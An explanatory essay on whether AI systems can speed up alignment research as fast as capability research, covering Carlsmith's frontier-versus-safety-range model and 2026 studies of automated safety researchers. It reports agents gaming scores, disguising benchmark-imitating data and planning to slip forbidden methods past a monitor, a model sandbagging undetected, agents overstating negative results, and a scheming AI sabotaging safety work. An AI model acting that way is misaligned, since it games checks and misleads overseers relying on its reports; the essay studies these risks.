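AI systems that speed up capability research could also speed up safety research, and AI companies have planned on this for years. The team that Leike and Sutskever led at OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human, then run it on vast amounts of compute. In *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic described a similar stage in which AI systems do safety research for people.

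If AI systems do the safety research, progress in safety depends partly on how capable they are. A stronger model is better at safety research, but it is also harder to control and can do more damage if its own aims are wrong. The plan works only if models become useful for safety research before they become dangerous.

### The frontier and the safety range

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a simple picture of this contest in a series of essays in 2025. Every AI developer has what Carlsmith calls a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has developed or deployed so far. It also has a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful systems it could develop or deploy safely. If F is the level of the frontier and R is the top of the range, the developer stays safe as long as:

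F ≤ R

Safety progress raises R, capability restraint keeps F from passing R, and people use risk evaluation to determine both levels. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers need a heat lamp to melt the slime (safety progress), a torch to see it (risk evaluation), and the patience to stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint).

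As Carlsmith explains in *AI for AI safety*, better AI systems help researchers build still better ones, which raises the frontier, F. Systems inside the safety range can also help researchers extend it, which makes it safe to use more capable systems for the next round of work. The range stays ahead if it grows at least as fast as the frontier, or if developers notice the frontier catching up and hold it back. Holding it back also slows safety research somewhat, because researchers must keep using weaker systems.

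Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a level of capability at which AI systems can greatly improve safety but can't yet take power from humanity, given the precautions around them. If people can slow AI only for a limited time, he thinks this may be the best time to do so, because each month would allow a lot of AI-assisted safety work. He isn't sure that such a level exists, or that developers would spend long there. He also acknowledges that a plan to race ahead and slow down only at the last moment invites skepticism, and that practice at slowing down early could make it easier to slow down later.

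In the comments, a critic called John questioned whether the two levels are separate enough to be worth distinguishing. He argued that most measures that change one also change the other, and that each company has its own frontier and range. Carlsmith replied that he had listed many of these complications himself and preferred a simple model. RLHF illustrates John's first point, since it arguably raised both levels. His point about separate companies is more serious for the plan, because a careful company that extends its own range doesn't reduce the danger from a careless rival unless the rival adopts the same methods. F ≤ R therefore has to hold for every developer with a dangerous system.

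### Why automation may favour capability

Capability is easier to measure than safety, and AI improves fastest where software can check the results, as it can in coding. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says AI companies have also worked harder on coding than on any other skill, partly because programmers earn a lot and better coding helps the companies automate their own research.

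In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. Some work, including much of capability research, aims to raise a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. Other work resembles ordinary science, where researchers ask whether an experiment was sound and what it predicts. In a third kind, which he calls conceptual research, no experiment or proof can settle the question in time, so people can only think and argue. Examples include philosophy and the overall argument that an untested kind of system is safe. People have a much worse record of reaching agreement in such fields, and Carlsmith expects safety research to need a good deal of conceptual research.

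A comment under *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that companies can ultimately check progress in capability against revenue, or even against the output of chips and electricity, whereas people have to rely on their own fallible judgement to assess alignment. Mistakes in capability research are also easy to recover from. If an AI system ruins a training run, the company loses some money and starts again, but if it makes a mistake in the safety case for a dangerous model, there may be no second attempt.

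The same AI systems can do both capability and safety research, which ought to help safety. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* notes that many alignment tasks are typical machine-learning engineering, such as debugging complicated code and finding good training data. An agent that can do this work for capability researchers can probably do it for safety researchers right away. But somebody still has to assign it to safety, and companies have a stronger commercial reason to assign it to work that brings in customers.

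The imbalance may not be large. Models that cheat on coding tasks waste capability researchers' time too, so companies have a strong incentive to find better ways of checking AI's work, and safety researchers can use those methods. Carlsmith adds that alignment experiments often need less compute. Capability research also involves more than improving metrics. Wiblin points out that coding is only one part of it, and takes up a shrinking share of AI company employees' time. AI's performance on messier, longer tasks could lag many years behind its coding.

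### When the two speed up by different amounts

An invented example shows how much a modest imbalance matters. Let a be the share of researchers' time that goes on work AI can take over, and s how many times faster AI does it. The research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Suppose AI works ten times as fast as people and can take over 80% of capability research but only 50% of safety research, because the other half is checking that people have to do themselves. Capability research would then go about 3.6 times as fast as before, and safety research about 1.8 times as fast.

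Suppose also that F and R each rose by one step a month before automation, and that R starts 12 steps above F. After automation, the gap shrinks by about 1.75 steps a month and closes in just under seven months, even though safety research is going faster than it ever has. With faster AI, the gap would close even sooner. If AI did its share of the work instantly, capability research would go five times as fast as before automation and safety research only twice as fast, so the gap would close in four months.

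One reply is to reserve more compute for safety. If safety research has 10% of the research compute, and the speed of both kinds of research rises with the square root of compute, then giving safety 30% would bring both to about 3.1 times their old pace. Capability research would lose only 12% of its speed. That would be a very good trade, but it assumes that safety researchers are short of compute. If they are waiting for people to check results, more compute can at most double their pace.

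Better ways of checking would help more in that case. If new tools halved the time people spend checking, safety research would go 3.3 times as fast and the 12-step gap would last more than four years. Developers could also use AI less in capability research, as Amodei's proposed waiting periods would require for new models. Halving the pace of capability research in this example would just about stop the gap from closing.

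Carlsmith proposes starting with safety work that people can test, then using the results to get better at judging the rest. For example, researchers could plant a subtle mistake in a philosophical argument and find people who don't notice it. They could then test whether listening to two AI systems debate the argument helps those people find the mistake. AI systems could design and run thousands of such experiments. The lessons may not carry over to questions where nobody knows the answer, but this is the most promising way to shorten the half of the work that AI can't do.

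### Ten failures that researchers can score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested what should be the easiest part of using AI systems to do safety research, which is reducing problems that are already known. Two of the three work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They had teams of AI agents try to reduce ten such problems, including deception, flattery of users and reward hacking, in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

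Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method, write a short paper describing it and submit the code to an automated monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their results, so each could build on the others' attempts. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

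For each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

Share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that rises from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n values together and takes the nth root. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 on two benchmarks give 0.4. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero, so an agent couldn't score well by improving just one. They also rejected methods that clearly weakened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

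Scores rose on all ten problems, and on each the top method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. The methods the researchers selected kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced bad behaviour in most of the simulated conversations used as a further check. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the approach depends on people supplying several good ones.

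Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten problems. Each had published on at least one of the ten and had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The setup strongly favoured the agents, because they tried about 150 methods per problem and kept the best, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it scored. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved safety and passed the capability check. A researcher might have fixed this after one trial run. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is not direct.

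An agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five of them for 48 hours cost roughly $960, not counting the processors. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results, though people had already chosen the problems and benchmarks and written the literature that the agents read.

A smaller experiment came closer to the real plan. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The two models are also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index,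 so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a model can align a much stronger successor.

Chen and colleagues do not claim that the results extend to research that is hard to judge, and they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further reinforcement learning. They also expect automation to get slower as the problems get harder. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour, but some failures may show up only after a model has worked on its own for days. Safety could then improve more slowly than capability, as in the invented example.

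### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, a much less defined task. It had to investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to tell when data in a table has drifted from what a model has learned, a problem close to anomaly detection. Both questions bear on safety. For each one, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate funds for computing and full access to the web. One author from each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

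Both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, from repairing crashed processors to running hundreds of experiments, and their early hypotheses resembled the original authors'. But they then gave up on good ideas after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents spent less than half their budget for model use.

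AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. If those reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train better research agents. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

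Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own way of answering the question. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, produced similar failures, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one company's model. Both models now have stronger successors, which may do better.

The contrast with Chen and colleagues' study supports the view that AI research agents depend on clear measures. But it doesn't show that capability research will advance faster than safety research, because capability researchers also need to choose good questions and abandon bad ideas. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at the frontier is open-ended. If most of it consists of raising scores, current agents could greatly speed up capability research while leaving the hardest safety questions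 to people.

### What the companies measure

Companies' own figures cover real research projects, but outsiders have few ways to check them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Such a share doesn't measure how good the work was or how much sooner it finished. Anthropic's claim that Claude writes 80% of its code is even harder to interpret because, as Wiblin argues, coding is a shrinking share of the job.

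OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI had also advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card does not mention this contribution.

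These figures describe AI research in general, so they can't show whether safety research is keeping up. The best clue is Anthropic's breakdown of its compute, in which safety's share was twice as high for research that AI carried out itself as for AI research as a whole. This suggests that automation doesn't neglect safety, but the breakdown only measures the resources used for safety research, while the worry about automation concerns the results.

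### Trusting the researcher

A misaligned model that designs the tests for its successor could leave a gap that lets a successor with similar aims pass. Connor Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, think this makes the plan to use AI for safety research circular, because developers would need aligned AI before they could safely use it to work out alignment. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further and would stop work on advanced AI and find ways to make people more intelligent first.

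Carlsmith answers that developers can get useful help without aligning a superintelligence. They need a system about as good as the best human researchers, which should be easier to build and check. Such a system might not be scheming, that is, secretly working towards goals of its own. People can judge whether its work is sound by examining the work itself or how the system produced it, much as an employer relies partly on checking a programmer's code and partly on knowing the programmer. They need to know more about the system when they are less able to judge the work.

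The danger is greatest when they can judge neither. A scheming AI could sabotage safety research while doing excellent capability research, which would widen the gap between the two without obvious signs of trouble. It could also hold back its best ideas. OpenAI found that Astra can deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, so this is already possible in at least some settings.

Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to check their agents' 1,601 attempts, and it caught cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents disguised training data that imitated the benchmarks, or planned how to get a forbidden method past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its problem, and none produced a method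 that the researchers reported. But the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and they discussed their plans in reasoning that the monitor could read. The monitor and the agents were also all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor could have shared the agents' blind spots, and the true rate of cheating may be higher.

Safety research by AI agents can also mislead people when the agents aren't cheating. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their two main runs. The agents reported their negative results candidly but drew far too broad conclusions from them. After a few signals inside a model failed to reveal a change in the data, one agent concluded that no internal signal would work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". An agent that studied deception in the same way might try a few weak tests, find nothing and report that the model was honest. *Automated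 Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) examines the plan to use agents for alignment research once developers have confirmed that the agents aren't scheming. In Chen and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that automation can still be dangerous because flawed human judgement lets the agents' errors through on tasks that are hard to supervise.

If developers can't rule out scheming, Carlsmith would first look for another plan, such as slowing down. If they go ahead anyway, he would give a suspect system only work that people can check very thoroughly, take away its chances to escape or manipulate anyone, and use the results to find out as soon as possible whether it is scheming. These limits would allow much experimental work but exclude most conceptual research, including much of the argument for trusting the system with more.
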